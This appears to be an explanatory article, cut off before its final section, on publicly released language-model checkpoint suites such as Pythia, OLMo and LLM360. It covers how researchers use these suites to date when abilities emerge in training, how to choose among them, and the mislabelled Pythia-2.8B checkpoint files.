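# Open checkpoint suites as a developmental record of language models, and what they can show about frontier training

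## What a checkpoint record is and what it is used to show

A checkpoint is a copy of a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints routinely, partly so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run, but most publish only the last one or none. A few groups publish many, usually with the training data and code, in a release called a checkpoint suite. Examples are Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and the models of the LLM360 project. Researchers use these suites to find out when a model gained an ability, such as copying a pattern or reciting a passage, and what in the training caused it.

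Most published runs are far smaller than frontier runs, which produce the most capable models of their time, and frontier developers keep their intermediate checkpoints private. Still, much of the interest in the open record comes from what it might imply about frontier training.

### Training, step by step

Language models work on tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should find "sugar" likely. The loss, or error, on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

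loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss through a long series of small corrections. The software runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Each such update is called a step. The general method is called stochastic gradient descent. It is "stochastic" because each batch is only a sample of the data.

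*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced that suite, reports a batch size of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so a run of about 300 billion tokens took 143,000 steps. EleutherAI saved each model's weights at the start, every 1,000 steps after that, and at ten additional points early on, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

The average loss usually falls smoothly, so it shows little about what the model is getting better at. Grammar and arithmetic could improve at different times and still add up to one smooth curve. Researchers therefore run separate tests on each checkpoint. The results of one test across a run's checkpoints form a trajectory.

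Developers also vary the size of the updates during a run, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule. In the experiments in *ArchSpace* (2026), a paper on model architectures, the learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, then falls to a tenth of its peak over the last fifth of the run. A thousand steps near the peak can therefore change the weights much more than a thousand steps at the end.

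A modern training run also has several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. The model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training turns the result into an assistant or a "thinking" model. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning then raises the probability of better answers relative to worse ones, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward from an automatic check or a grader. The stages overlap, since the Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and samples of step-by-step reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training.

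### What the file holds

Running a model requires only its weights and the code that defines its architecture. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide to the widely used PyTorch software, lists what else is needed to resume training: the state of the optimizer, the position reached in the data and the latest loss. The optimizer is the part of the software that uses the loss to update the weights. Common optimizers keep running averages of past corrections for every weight, so a checkpoint that includes them is often two to three times the size of the model alone. Some public suites leave out the optimizer state, and a researcher who restarts a run without it is not continuing exactly the same run.

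Two successive checkpoints may differ in billions of numbers, but nothing in either shows which text caused the difference. Pythia comes with a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. This helps a great deal, but it only gives a list of everything the model processed between two checkpoints, without showing which passages caused the change.

### A claim in five parts

Claims based on checkpoint records tend to take the form "training of this kind produces behaviour B, at this stage, because of this pressure". A pressure is any feature of the data or training objective that makes the updates favour B. For example, if B is a habit of agreeing with the user, the claim might be that reinforcement learning on human ratings produces the habit late in training because raters prefer to hear that they are right. Such a claim combines several assertions that need different evidence: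 that B arises, when it arises, in what order relative to other behaviours, why, and (usually left unstated) that the same holds in frontier runs.

Even a claim only that B arises requires a comparison with a state in which B was absent. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for more study of training itself, notes that two popular tools for inspecting a network's internals, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, yield plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. What these tools find in a trained model may therefore not come from training. Running them on a checkpoint from step zero, before any training, reveals this problem.

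Checkpoints most directly show when a change occurs during training. EleutherAI found that in Pythia models with 2.8 billion or more parameters (weights), accuracy on certain tasks became correlated with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation throughout.

The order in which a model learns skills matters because a skill cannot depend on another that arrives after it. In the preprint *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families on 91 small tasks. Some tasks chained others together, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order.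 They mostly learned chained tasks after the component tasks. The models agreed on the order when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, but not when it counted as learned at a fraction of each model's own best score, so the order depends partly on how learning is defined.

Explaining why a model developed as it did is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened under different training. *Pythia* includes an early direct test. EleutherAI took checkpoints of four model sizes, with their optimizer states, from 21 billion tokens before the end of training. It then repeated the rest of the run on the same text, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. Measured gender bias fell on the targeted benchmark. Since everything else stayed the same, the pronoun change is the natural explanation, at least for that benchmark and for a change made late in the run.

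In the preprint *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model (254 million parameters) on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before some 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and compared its trajectory with that of a model trained only on the text. The first model reached 80% average accuracy on a set of 17 simple tasks 36 billion text tokens sooner. Extra training alone does not seem to explain the gain, since a third model, trained first on sorting and similar algorithms for the same number of tokens, finished no better than the text-only model (76.8% against 77.3%, with 87.4% for logic). The 17 tasks were those on which at least one of the models given such preliminary training had reached 80%, which may exaggerate its benefit.

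Measurements on a small open run cannot settle the part of the claim about frontier runs without a further argument about what stays the same as runs grow.

### Why the finished model is not enough

If a finished model agrees too readily with its users, the tendency could have come from any of several stages of training. The model may have learned it in pretraining, since people in ordinary text often agree with each other. The tendency may also have come from instruction data during mid-training or, as claimed, from reinforcement learning. Tests on the final weights can measure how strong the tendency is without showing which stage produced it.

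Guessing which training stage produced a skill can lead to large errors. *How2Everything* (2026), a paper on how-to instructions, reports scores for OLMo 2 models at successive stages. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.43 at the end of pretraining, 22.29 after mid-training and 27.36 after post-training. Mid-training therefore added nearly 12 points and post-training about 5, even though writing usable instructions looks like the kind of skill post-training is meant to teach. In the 1-billion-parameter model, post-training lowered the score slightly, from 6.39 to 5.96.

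The same goes for structures inside the network. Some neurons respond only to a single class of input, and researchers once hoped that these neurons would explain how a network tells the classes apart. Later work found that they harm performance, and Biderman and colleagues credit a study of the training process with the explanation that they are left over from an early phase. Someone with only the final weights could easily mistake these neurons for a useful part of the network.

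Naomi Saphra, a researcher on training dynamics, compares such mistakes to the folk tales that explain how the leopard got its spots. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she describes nearly making one herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and found clusters of models that generalized differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate regions, but one cluster might equally have been slow runs that would later join the other. The intermediate checkpoints largely supported the first explanation, since models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over.

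This work is needed even where the training pressure seems obvious. When training rewards a behaviour and the model shows it, the reward may not be the cause, because training also favours whatever happens to accompany the behaviour, and the model may have unrelated reasons for it. Even a correct explanation can be hard to confirm. EleutherAI's researchers expected their models to memorize text seen late in training more readily than text seen early, but their first experiments found no effect of position. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods supported the original idea, but until then nobody had grounds for saying it was right.

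Experiments are still needed even when a run is watched closely. As Saphra puts it, "Causal claims require interventions!" Trott describes a study that combined observation with experiment. He and a colleague studied how small Pythia models resolve the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". The ability improved sharply around step 1,000, just as certain attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) began to link the ambiguous word to its cue. Because this timing alone would be weak evidence that the heads contributed, they disabled those heads at each checkpoint. Performance dropped by more than when they disabled random heads, except early in training, before the models had developed the ability. The experiment supports the view that the heads contribute to the behaviour, but only a change to the training could test why training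 produced them.

Some claims can be checked without a checkpoint record. Saphra grants, for example, that a neuron's response to a certain kind of word is a fact about the finished model, so it can be checked in that model alone.

### Growth, descent and burial

Researchers in this field borrow from biology. Saphra, who prefers evolution as a model, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," adapting a well-known line about biology by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. The research group Timaeus calls its approach developmental interpretability, and the episode about it on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution is titled *Embryology of AI*. Both comparisons concern what happens within a training run, although in biology evolution and embryology deal with different kinds of history.

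The checkpoints of a single training run resemble a record of ontogeny, the development of one individual, because they show the same model at successive stages. Successive releases from one developer look more like phylogeny, the descent of one kind of organism from another. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, for example, the Allen Institute changed the data and added a long-document training stage. If a behaviour is absent from OLMo 2 and present in Olmo 3, comparing the two models does not show when it appeared within either run.

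A smaller model in a suite is neither an early stage of a larger one nor its ancestor, even when both processed the same text in the same order, as Pythia's eight sizes did. The distinction matters for predicting memorization. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a large model's own intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will have memorized by the end of training.

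The comparison with growth also has limits. A genome shaped by past selection controls an embryo's development, whereas a pretraining run normally starts from random weights and is directed by the data and the developer's schedule. An experimenter can also return a model to an earlier state and retrain it on different text, as EleutherAI did with the pronouns. Models can be merged as well. The Olmo 3 team carried out mid-training for the 32-billion-parameter model as two parallel runs and combined the results, so the merged model has two immediate predecessors. Finally, a single run shows the development of only one individual, and a run with another seed may have a different history.

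Taphonomy, a term from palaeontology, is the study of how remains survive, change or disappear before anyone finds them. The Soviet palaeontologist Ivan Efremov coined the word and, in *Taphonomy* (1940), defined it as "the science of the laws of embedding", meaning the passage of animal remains from the living world into rock. He complained that his colleagues built theories of descent as though fossils gave a complete picture of past life. For example, they long took beds full of small, mostly larval amphibians to represent the typical land fauna of the late Carboniferous, so finds of large, advanced forms in older rocks astonished them. The beds had been forest pools, where the young animals swarmed. Sixty years later, Behrensmeyer, Kidwell and Gastaldo (2000; online 2019), in *Taphonomy and paleobiology*, credited the field with diverse roles in the study of ancient life.

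Developers shape a checkpoint record by deciding which runs to save, how often to save checkpoints and which ones to publish. A reader who does not know those decisions may mistake a gap in the published files for the absence of a behaviour, or assume that the small runs some groups released are representative of all training.

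## The released suites and how to choose among them

No public suite works for every question. Pythia has the fullest record of the start of training, but its models processed only about a twentieth as much text as Olmo 3's did. Olmo 3 covers every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it has no checkpoints between the untrained weights and step 1,000. Before testing when a behaviour appears, researchers need to know which parts of training each suite's checkpoints cover.

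The most useful figure is the release spacing, the distance between neighbouring published checkpoints, because no study of those checkpoints can date a change more precisely than that. Developers usually give the spacing in steps, which can mislead because the number of tokens per step varies between models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists the last pretraining step and the token count for three OLMo 2 models in its *OLMo* code repository. Dividing tokens by steps gives about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4.2 million for the 7-billion and 8.4 million for the 13-billion. Checkpoints released every 1,000 steps would therefore be about 2.1 billion tokens apart for the smallest of these models and 8.4 billion apart for the largest.

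The table lists the four best-documented suites. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion. The token distances for the OLMo models come from the same kind of division.

| | Pythia | OLMo 1 | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | EleutherAI, 2023 | Ai2, February 2024 | Ai2, 2024–25 | Ai2, November 2025 |
| Model sizes | Eight, 70M to 12B | 1B, 7B | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 7B, 32B |
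| Pretraining tokens | 300B | 3T (1B), 2.5T (7B) | 4T (1B, 7B), 5T (13B), 6T (32B) | Up to 5.9T |
| Checkpoints per model | 154 | More than 500 | Roughly 900 in pretraining (7B, estimate) | All intermediate checkpoints; no count given |
| First checkpoint after initialization | Step 1 (2.1M tokens) | Step 1,000 (4.4B tokens, 7B) | 7B: step 150 (0.6B tokens); 1B: step 1,000 (2.1B tokens), in a later rerun | None before step 1,000 |
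| Release spacing | 2.1B tokens from step 1,000 on | 4.4B tokens (7B) | 7B: mostly 4.2B tokens; 1B: apparently 21B early in the original run | Labels give steps, not tokens |
| Data and data order | The Pile; a tool rebuilds every batch | Dolma; tools rebuild the order | Public data files and training configurations | Public data mixes for every stage |
| Logs and measurements | Benchmark results by step | Full training metrics | Training logs for each run | Training code and data recipes |
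| Seeds | One run per size and data version | One run per size, plus a 7B twin on other hardware | One pretraining run per size; several mid-training runs | One pretraining run per size; two mid-training runs for the 32B |
| Stages | Pretraining | Pretraining; an April 2024 version adds a short final stage | Pretraining, mid-training, post-training | Pretraining, mid-training, long documents, post-training |

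### Pythia

EleutherAI built Pythia because no existing suite met its needs. According to the survey in *Pythia*, the model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in the earlier GPT-Neo family, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT. Some models had more, usually the smaller ones, so a large number of checkpoints at one size did not mean the other sizes had as many.

The suite contains 16 training runs. EleutherAI trained each of eight model sizes once on the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-70M* lists ten extra early checkpoints for each run, at steps doubling from 1 to 512. Including step 0, eleven of each run's 154 checkpoints fall in the first 0.4% of training. There are no checkpoints between step 512 and step 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens, which is nearly as much text as the model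 had processed by step 512.

The two data versions allow a comparison that no other suite in the table offers. The deduplicated Pile holds 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, starting the second pass near step 98,700. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after that step to see the effect of repetition. EleutherAI found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. The ordinary Pile holds 334 billion tokens, more than the run used, so the standard models were not trained on all of it. Counts of how often a name or phrase appeared in a model's training should therefore come from the reconstructed batches, not from the Pile as a whole.

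Pythia is also the best suite for comparing sizes, because all eight models processed the same batches in the same order for the same number of steps. However, the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest, and depth doesn't rise steadily with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion model has only 16. Model names such as 70M give the total parameter count, including the embedding tables, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for tokens. Without those tables, the 70M model has 18.9 million parameters. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total count, but about 600 times by the count without embeddings, so a claim about how a behaviour scales depends on which count the study used.

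Readers of early Pythia studies should check which version the researchers used, because EleutherAI trained the suite twice and the first version is still online. That version had no checkpoints between initialization and step 1,000. Three of its model sizes used batches twice as large as the others, and its two largest models ended with a learning rate of zero while the rest stopped at a tenth of their peak. The retrained suite removed these differences. EleutherAI also renamed every model in January 2023, so today's 160M model appears in older work as 125M, and today's 12B as 13B.

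### OLMo 1 and OLMo 2

Ai2's OLMo extended the record to runs about ten times as long. *OLMo* (2024) announces more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, along with the complete training metrics and tools that show which data the model processed at each step. The *Model Card for OLMo 7B* adds that Ai2 lost a few of the files because of an error.

The last regular checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, from step 556,000, has a learning rate still above zero, while Ai2 brought the rate down to zero for the final model. A researcher who plots the two on one line may mistake the effect of that reduction for ordinary progress. Ai2 also released a "twin" 7B model, which it trained for 2 trillion tokens on AMD processors at a Finnish supercomputing centre instead of the Nvidia processors used for the main model. The main run has a checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens, so researchers can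 compare the two at equal length, though a single pair gives only a rough idea of how much runs differ.

The 7B model of April 2024 was trained with an early form of the stage called mid-training in later releases. According to the *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024), Ai2 planned a learning-rate schedule for 3 trillion tokens but stopped at 2 trillion, while the rate was still high. It then trained the model for another 50 billion tokens on a selection of better text while lowering the rate linearly to zero. This second stage added 2 to 3 points to benchmark performance. Since the data and the learning rate changed at the same time, we can't tell from these checkpoints alone which change produced the gain.

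OLMo 2 has four sizes, but they don't form a controlled series like Pythia's. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists pretraining lengths from 4 to 6 trillion tokens, or one pass through the data for the two smallest models and one and a half for the largest. Ai2 also trained the 32B model with new software. Batch size grows with model size, so the models reach the same token count at different steps. After a trillion tokens, the 1B model had taken about 477,000 steps, the 7B about 238,000 and the 13B about 119,000. Comparing them at the same step would therefore match the 1B model with a 7B model that had processed twice as much text, or a 13B model that had processed four times as much.

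The checkpoints are spaced less regularly than the "at minimum every 1000 training steps" that Ai2 offers. In *Stage clarifications*, the Hugging Face user Neelectric listed the files for the 7B model and found seven of the expected steps missing, including 100,000 and 317,000, and extra checkpoints at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 2,150. Ai2 replied that it had no strict rule of 1,000-step intervals. The missing steps matter little, since each one only doubles a gap of 4.2 billion tokens, and the extra checkpoints make this the only model in the OLMo line with several from before step 1,000, which makes them valuable.

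Ai2 later filled in the early record of its 1B model with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which contains a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps over the first 37,000, or about 78 billion tokens. Ai2 made these checkpoints by loading the original untrained weights and rerunning the start of training. It warns that the result isn't identical to the original run, since large training jobs don't repeat exactly even from the same starting point. The two repositories share steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which suggests that the original had one checkpoint every 10,000 steps in this stretch. The two runs are closely related, but an onset found in the rerun may fall at a different step in the official model. Researchers can compare the runs at the shared steps to measure how far they had diverged, which also gives a rough lower limit on how much difference between runs is noise.

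OLMo 2 includes repeated mid-training runs. Ai2 took the 7B model at the end of pretraining and trained it three times on 50 billion tokens of selected text, in a different order each time, then averaged the three sets of weights. For the 13B model, it averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. No single run therefore produced the final 7B or 13B weights. Ai2 also ran mid-training three times for the 1B model but kept one run as the final model, so its path from pretraining through mid-training is continuous. For post-training, Ai2 released weights from every 20 steps of reinforcement learning for *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*.

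### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes closest to a record of how developers now build models. Ettinger and colleagues say they released all intermediate checkpoints and the final model from each stage. After pretraining and mid-training, the 7B model went through 50 billion tokens of long-document training and the 32B model through 100 billion. Their launch announcement also describes checkpoints from several separate post-training routes, all starting from the same base model.

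The data is as important as the weights. Ai2 drew the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix from a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific documents, code, mathematics and reference text, with a larger share of code and mathematics than in its earlier releases. The mid-training mix came from a separate pool of about 2.2 trillion tokens. Ai2 also published smaller samples, of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training, which let groups with little computing power run experiments on similar text.

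Olmo 3 is awkward for dating onsets, partly because it has a gap in its checkpoints before step 1,000. The checkpoint names described in Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* also omit the running token count that OLMo 2's names include, giving only the stage and step. A researcher therefore has to look up the batch size and convert steps to tokens before comparing an Olmo 3 onset with one from another suite.

### LLM360, sparser releases and the largest open models

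Besides these four, the most often cited suites are LLM360's Amber and Crystal, which have 7 billion parameters each. Amber's checkpoints are numbered 0 to 359, which makes it one of the denser records, but the numbers give the checkpoints' order, not their training steps. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on how models learn to turn internal states into words, compared the public suites and passed over Amber for this reason. Crystal's record is split into phases with different mixtures of ordinary text and code, which is an obstacle for someone who wants one uninterrupted run but could be useful for studying what happens when the mixture changes.

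Some releases have widely spaced checkpoints. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, has its first intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has a checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, 45 times Pythia's regular spacing. If an ability appears between two SmolLM3 checkpoints, researchers can only place its onset within an interval nearly a third as long as an entire Pythia run. They can still use such checkpoints to study slow change over a long run, or to check whether something was present before mid-training.

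A few suites of small models vary one thing at a time. PolyPythias repeats the training of small Pythia models with different random seeds, and DataDecide trains models on many data mixtures.

For the largest models, the label "fully open" doesn't guarantee that intermediate checkpoints are available. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with two other large models they class as fully open, Marin 32B from Stanford and Apertus 70B from the Swiss AI initiative. They use the term to mean that the training data, code and weights are public, a standard a developer can meet by publishing only the final weights. The same caution applies to LLM360's larger models, K2-65B and K2-V2. The quickest check is to list the branches of the model's repository, since developers on Hugging Face usually store each checkpoint as a separate branch. Ai2's model cards include a few lines of code that print this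 list. This is worth doing before planning any study because the actual list can differ from the description, as it does for OLMo 2.

### Matching the suite to the claim

The choice of suite should depend on the claim being tested, especially on when in training the change is likely to occur. Only Pythia can closely date a behaviour that appears within the first billion tokens, because it has ten trained checkpoints from that period and the 7B OLMo 2 model has one. This advantage disappears for a behaviour that appears after 100 billion tokens, when a checkpoint every 4 billion tokens is nearly as good as one every 2 billion. The longer OLMo runs are also useful for behaviours that appear late. Pythia's runs stop at 300 billion tokens, so if its models never show a behaviour, they may just have needed more text, though they may also have been too small or trained on the wrong data for it.

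Early dates also need care because developers differ in how long they let the learning rate rise at the start of a run, a phase called warm-up. Ai2 used 5,000 warm-up steps (about 22 billion tokens) for the first 7B OLMo model and 2,500 for the April 2024 version. Step 2,000 therefore fell at a different point in the schedule for each, even though the two models are the same size and come from the same laboratory. When the date of an early onset differs between two suites, the difference in warm-up may be the only cause.

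Testing whether larger models learn something sooner, or learn something that small ones never do, requires models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. Pythia is the natural choice. OLMo 2 covers a higher range of sizes, but its 13B model was trained with larger batches and on a trillion more tokens than its 1B model, and either could explain a difference between them. At the same token count, the 13B model has had fewer updates, and at the same step count, it has processed more text.

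Claims about chance need repeated runs, and few are available. Pythia's two data versions don't count as repeated runs because the models were trained on different text. OLMo 2's three mid-training runs share the same pretraining on trillions of tokens, so they show only how much the order of the final 50 billion tokens matters. The rerun of the 1B model shows what happens when the starting weights stay the same. To find out whether a whole run would have gone differently with other initial weights, a researcher has to use PolyPythias, whose models are small.

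For claims about current practice, it matters more that a suite was trained like current models than that it has closely spaced checkpoints. EleutherAI trained Pythia in a single stage and never turned it into an assistant. Its training data, the Pile, includes code and scientific papers, but Pythia has no later stage that concentrates on selected material of this kind. Researchers therefore can't use it to test findings about such a stage, its instruction examples, or the falling learning rate that usually accompanies it. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both include such a stage.

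To show which text caused a change in a model, a researcher needs the order of the training data. A public corpus alone shows only which text could have been used in training. With the order, a researcher can identify the text that was used and, with the optimizer state as well, repeat part of the training run on altered text, as in EleutherAI's pronoun experiment. Pythia and the first OLMo release include tools for this.

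Storage also limits the choice. At two bytes per weight, all 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model take up about 3.6 terabytes, compared with about 22 gigabytes for the smallest. Most studies therefore measure only some of the checkpoints, at wider intervals than the release provides. It makes sense to test a few widely spaced checkpoints first, then every checkpoint in the interval where the behaviour appears. This method can miss a behaviour that appears and vanishes between two of the first samples.

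Often no suite meets every requirement. A researcher can then use one suite to find an effect and another to check it. If the effect appears in both, it probably doesn't depend on the details of one training recipe. If the effect is missing from the second suite, the result is harder to interpret because the suites differ in many ways.

### One choice worked through

He and colleagues explain their own choice in unusual detail. At each position in a text, a language model produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarizes what it has worked out so far. The unembedding matrix turns this into a prediction. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is the product of the hidden state with that token's row:

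score of token v = h · w_v

Here h is the hidden state and w_v is the row for v. Training changes both, but the researchers wanted to track only the rows across checkpoints.

They therefore needed access to the matrix itself, enough checkpoints around step 1,000 to resolve the early changes in its rows, and a fixed vocabulary, so that a given row always belonged to the same token. Pythia met all three requirements. Its sizes also share one vocabulary and one data order, and its unembedding matrix is separate from the table that converts incoming tokens to vectors. Some other models use one table for both jobs, so its rows would also change for reasons unrelated to prediction.

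Most of the rejected suites have too few early checkpoints, a gap that extra work can't fill. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. The previews of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, start even later, at step 2,500 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The checkpoints for TinyLlama and SmolLM3 are too sparse. The April 2024 OLMo has fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo 2. The Tri models, from Trillion Labs, have wide gaps between checkpoints and a multilingual data mix that would have required new controls.

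Other objections were about how much work a suite would take or how well it fit the question. Amber's numbering, Crystal's need for special loading code and the undocumented early schedule of the Cerebras-GPT checkpoints make those suites harder to use, but they don't prove that the necessary states are missing. Another team with more time, or with a question about the later part of training, might reasonably have chosen one of them. The suites were rejected for this one question, so the list of rejections shouldn't be used as a general ranking.

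The researchers also included the 7B OLMo 2 model, whose checkpoints start at step 150. Its architecture, vocabulary, data, optimizer and schedule all differ from Pythia's, so they used it to check whether the result held under another training recipe, rather than as another point in Pythia's range of sizes.

The researchers then picked 32 checkpoints from each model before fitting anything, so they could not choose ones that favored their result. Twenty of the 32 Pythia checkpoints come from before step 10,000. After step 47,000 the samples are about 14,000 steps apart, or 29 billion tokens. In OLMo 2 the later samples are mostly 63,000 steps apart, or 264 billion tokens, and one gap is twice that. This selection suits a study of early change. It would be weak evidence that nothing sudden happens late in training, because the later samples are so far apart and the suites include many checkpoints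 between them.

In Pythia, the rows changed most between about step 512 and step 1,600. The suite has only three checkpoints from step 512 to step 2,000, so even the densest early record available gives only an outline of this period. In Olmo 3, a change before step 1,000 would look like a single jump from the untrained model.

The public checkpoints also couldn't show whether how fast the rows learn controls the timing, because no developer had varied that speed alone. He and his colleagues trained four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order. Three differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix, and the fourth had a shorter warm-up. Each took about 21 hours on one graphics processor. When no suite fits, a small purpose-built run like this may be the better choice, and it takes few resources if a developer has already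 published the data and its order. But the team trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing would vary with the seed.

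## Checking that a checkpoint is what its label says

After choosing a suite, a researcher needs to check that each file holds the weights its label names. A file can hold weights from the wrong step, or from a different model, and still load without an error. All checkpoints of one model have the same architecture and practically the same file size, and the loading software only needs the right number of weights in the right arrangement.

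### The Pythia-2.8B files

The clearest known case involves the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) wanted to know whether EleutherAI had trained the deduplicated version of this model on the wrong text. Li needed a sound copy of the untrained weights, so first compared the five sets of 2.8B files on Hugging Face. The two oldest sets, from the since-replaced v0 suite, showed no problems. The files for the standard model, which should come from training on the ordinary Pile, were faulty in all three newer sets, and the deduplicated files were also faulty in one of them.

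The current repository holds the checkpoints labeled as the standard model's both as single files and as shards (weights split across several smaller files). The single files contain identical weights at every step. Li examined an older set with the same fault and found that its weights nearly matched those of the finished deduplicated model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.99, compared with about 0.45 between the standard and deduplicated v0 models. The shards change from step to step, but each is a copy of the deduplicated model's file at that step. By this account, the repository contained no true checkpoint of the standard model, including the final one.

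*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint on when information inside a model begins to affect its output, reports that an automatic check found the same fault before Xun collected any results. Xun dates Li's post to 25 February 2026 and cites another report from 6 March, issue 195 in Pythia's GitHub repository. The issue's title lists the identical checkpoints as steps 0 to 6,300. That range is a poor guide to where the fault ends, because Pythia has no checkpoint labelled 6,300 and Li found the single files identical at every step.

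The weight files on the main branch of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* are listed as more than two years old, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for years. An automatic converter added one of the two single-file formats, which may explain why both have the same fault.

Li's post ends with a note that EleutherAI was fixing the files, but the repair may not be complete. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) left the intermediate checkpoints of the 2.8B and 12B models out of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a study of how models compensate for internal damage, because they couldn't establish where the files came from. One of the study's random seeds is 20260908, which looks like a date in September 2026, six months after the fault became public. Repairing the files on Hugging Face also doesn't fix copies made earlier. The *Pythia* page of Unity, a computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts,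 lists a copy of the suite downloaded in April 2025, including the 2.8B model.

Li's original suspicion also proved well founded. Starting from the deduplicated model's untrained weights, Li repeated the beginning of training on both versions of the Pile and measured each result's distance from the published checkpoint. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one, and the standard Pile came closer in every setup that tested both. In the same test on the 70M model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected if EleutherAI had trained that model on the right data. None of the reproductions matched the published weights exactly, and Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

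If Li is right, the newer 2.8B release can't show what deduplication does. The standard repository holds copies of the deduplicated model, and that model was probably trained on the standard text. It also wouldn't have started a second pass through its data near step 98,700, as the other deduplicated models did.

### What the duplicates do to an onset date

Xun replaced the faulty files and then measured how well the 2.8B model's answer scores agreed with the correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.534 at step 1,000, 0.687 at step 16,000, 0.791 at step 32,000 and 0.968 at the end of training. If a behaviour counts as present at 0.75, this one appeared between steps 16,000 and 32,000, or between about 34 and 67 billion tokens.

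If the finished deduplicated model does about as well as the standard one, the faulty single files would score about 0.97 at every step. The behaviour would meet the criterion at step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint Xun tested, so a researcher would conclude that it arises within the first 2.1 billion tokens, at least sixteen times too early. Testing step 0 would expose the mistake, since an untrained network can't score 0.97. The duplicates would also hide any behaviour that appears halfway through training and later vanishes.

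The shards are harder to detect because they produce a believable trajectory. The scores rise gradually from an untrained start, but they belong to another run. The onset may or may not be close to the right one, and there is no way to tell from the curve. Someone comparing the standard and deduplicated 2.8B models would get exactly the same onset for both and might conclude that repeated text has no effect on it.

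Duplicates that cover only part of a run cause a different error. If all the files from step 0 to step 6,000 held the untrained weights, a behaviour that arose at step 2,000 would seem to arise between steps 6,000 and 7,000. It would also look sudden, because 7,000 steps of learning would fall between two neighbouring files.

A single missing checkpoint does less harm than a damaged one. It widens an onset interval from 1,000 steps to 2,000, whereas a damaged checkpoint could create a false dip, or a false onset if the study accepts the first checkpoint that meets its criterion. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists issues whose titles report that the 12B model lacked its checkpoints for steps 4,000 and 32,000, that a 6.9B checkpoint was missing, and that the deduplicated 12B model might have an error at step 32,000. All three issues are closed.

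### Version changes that mislead

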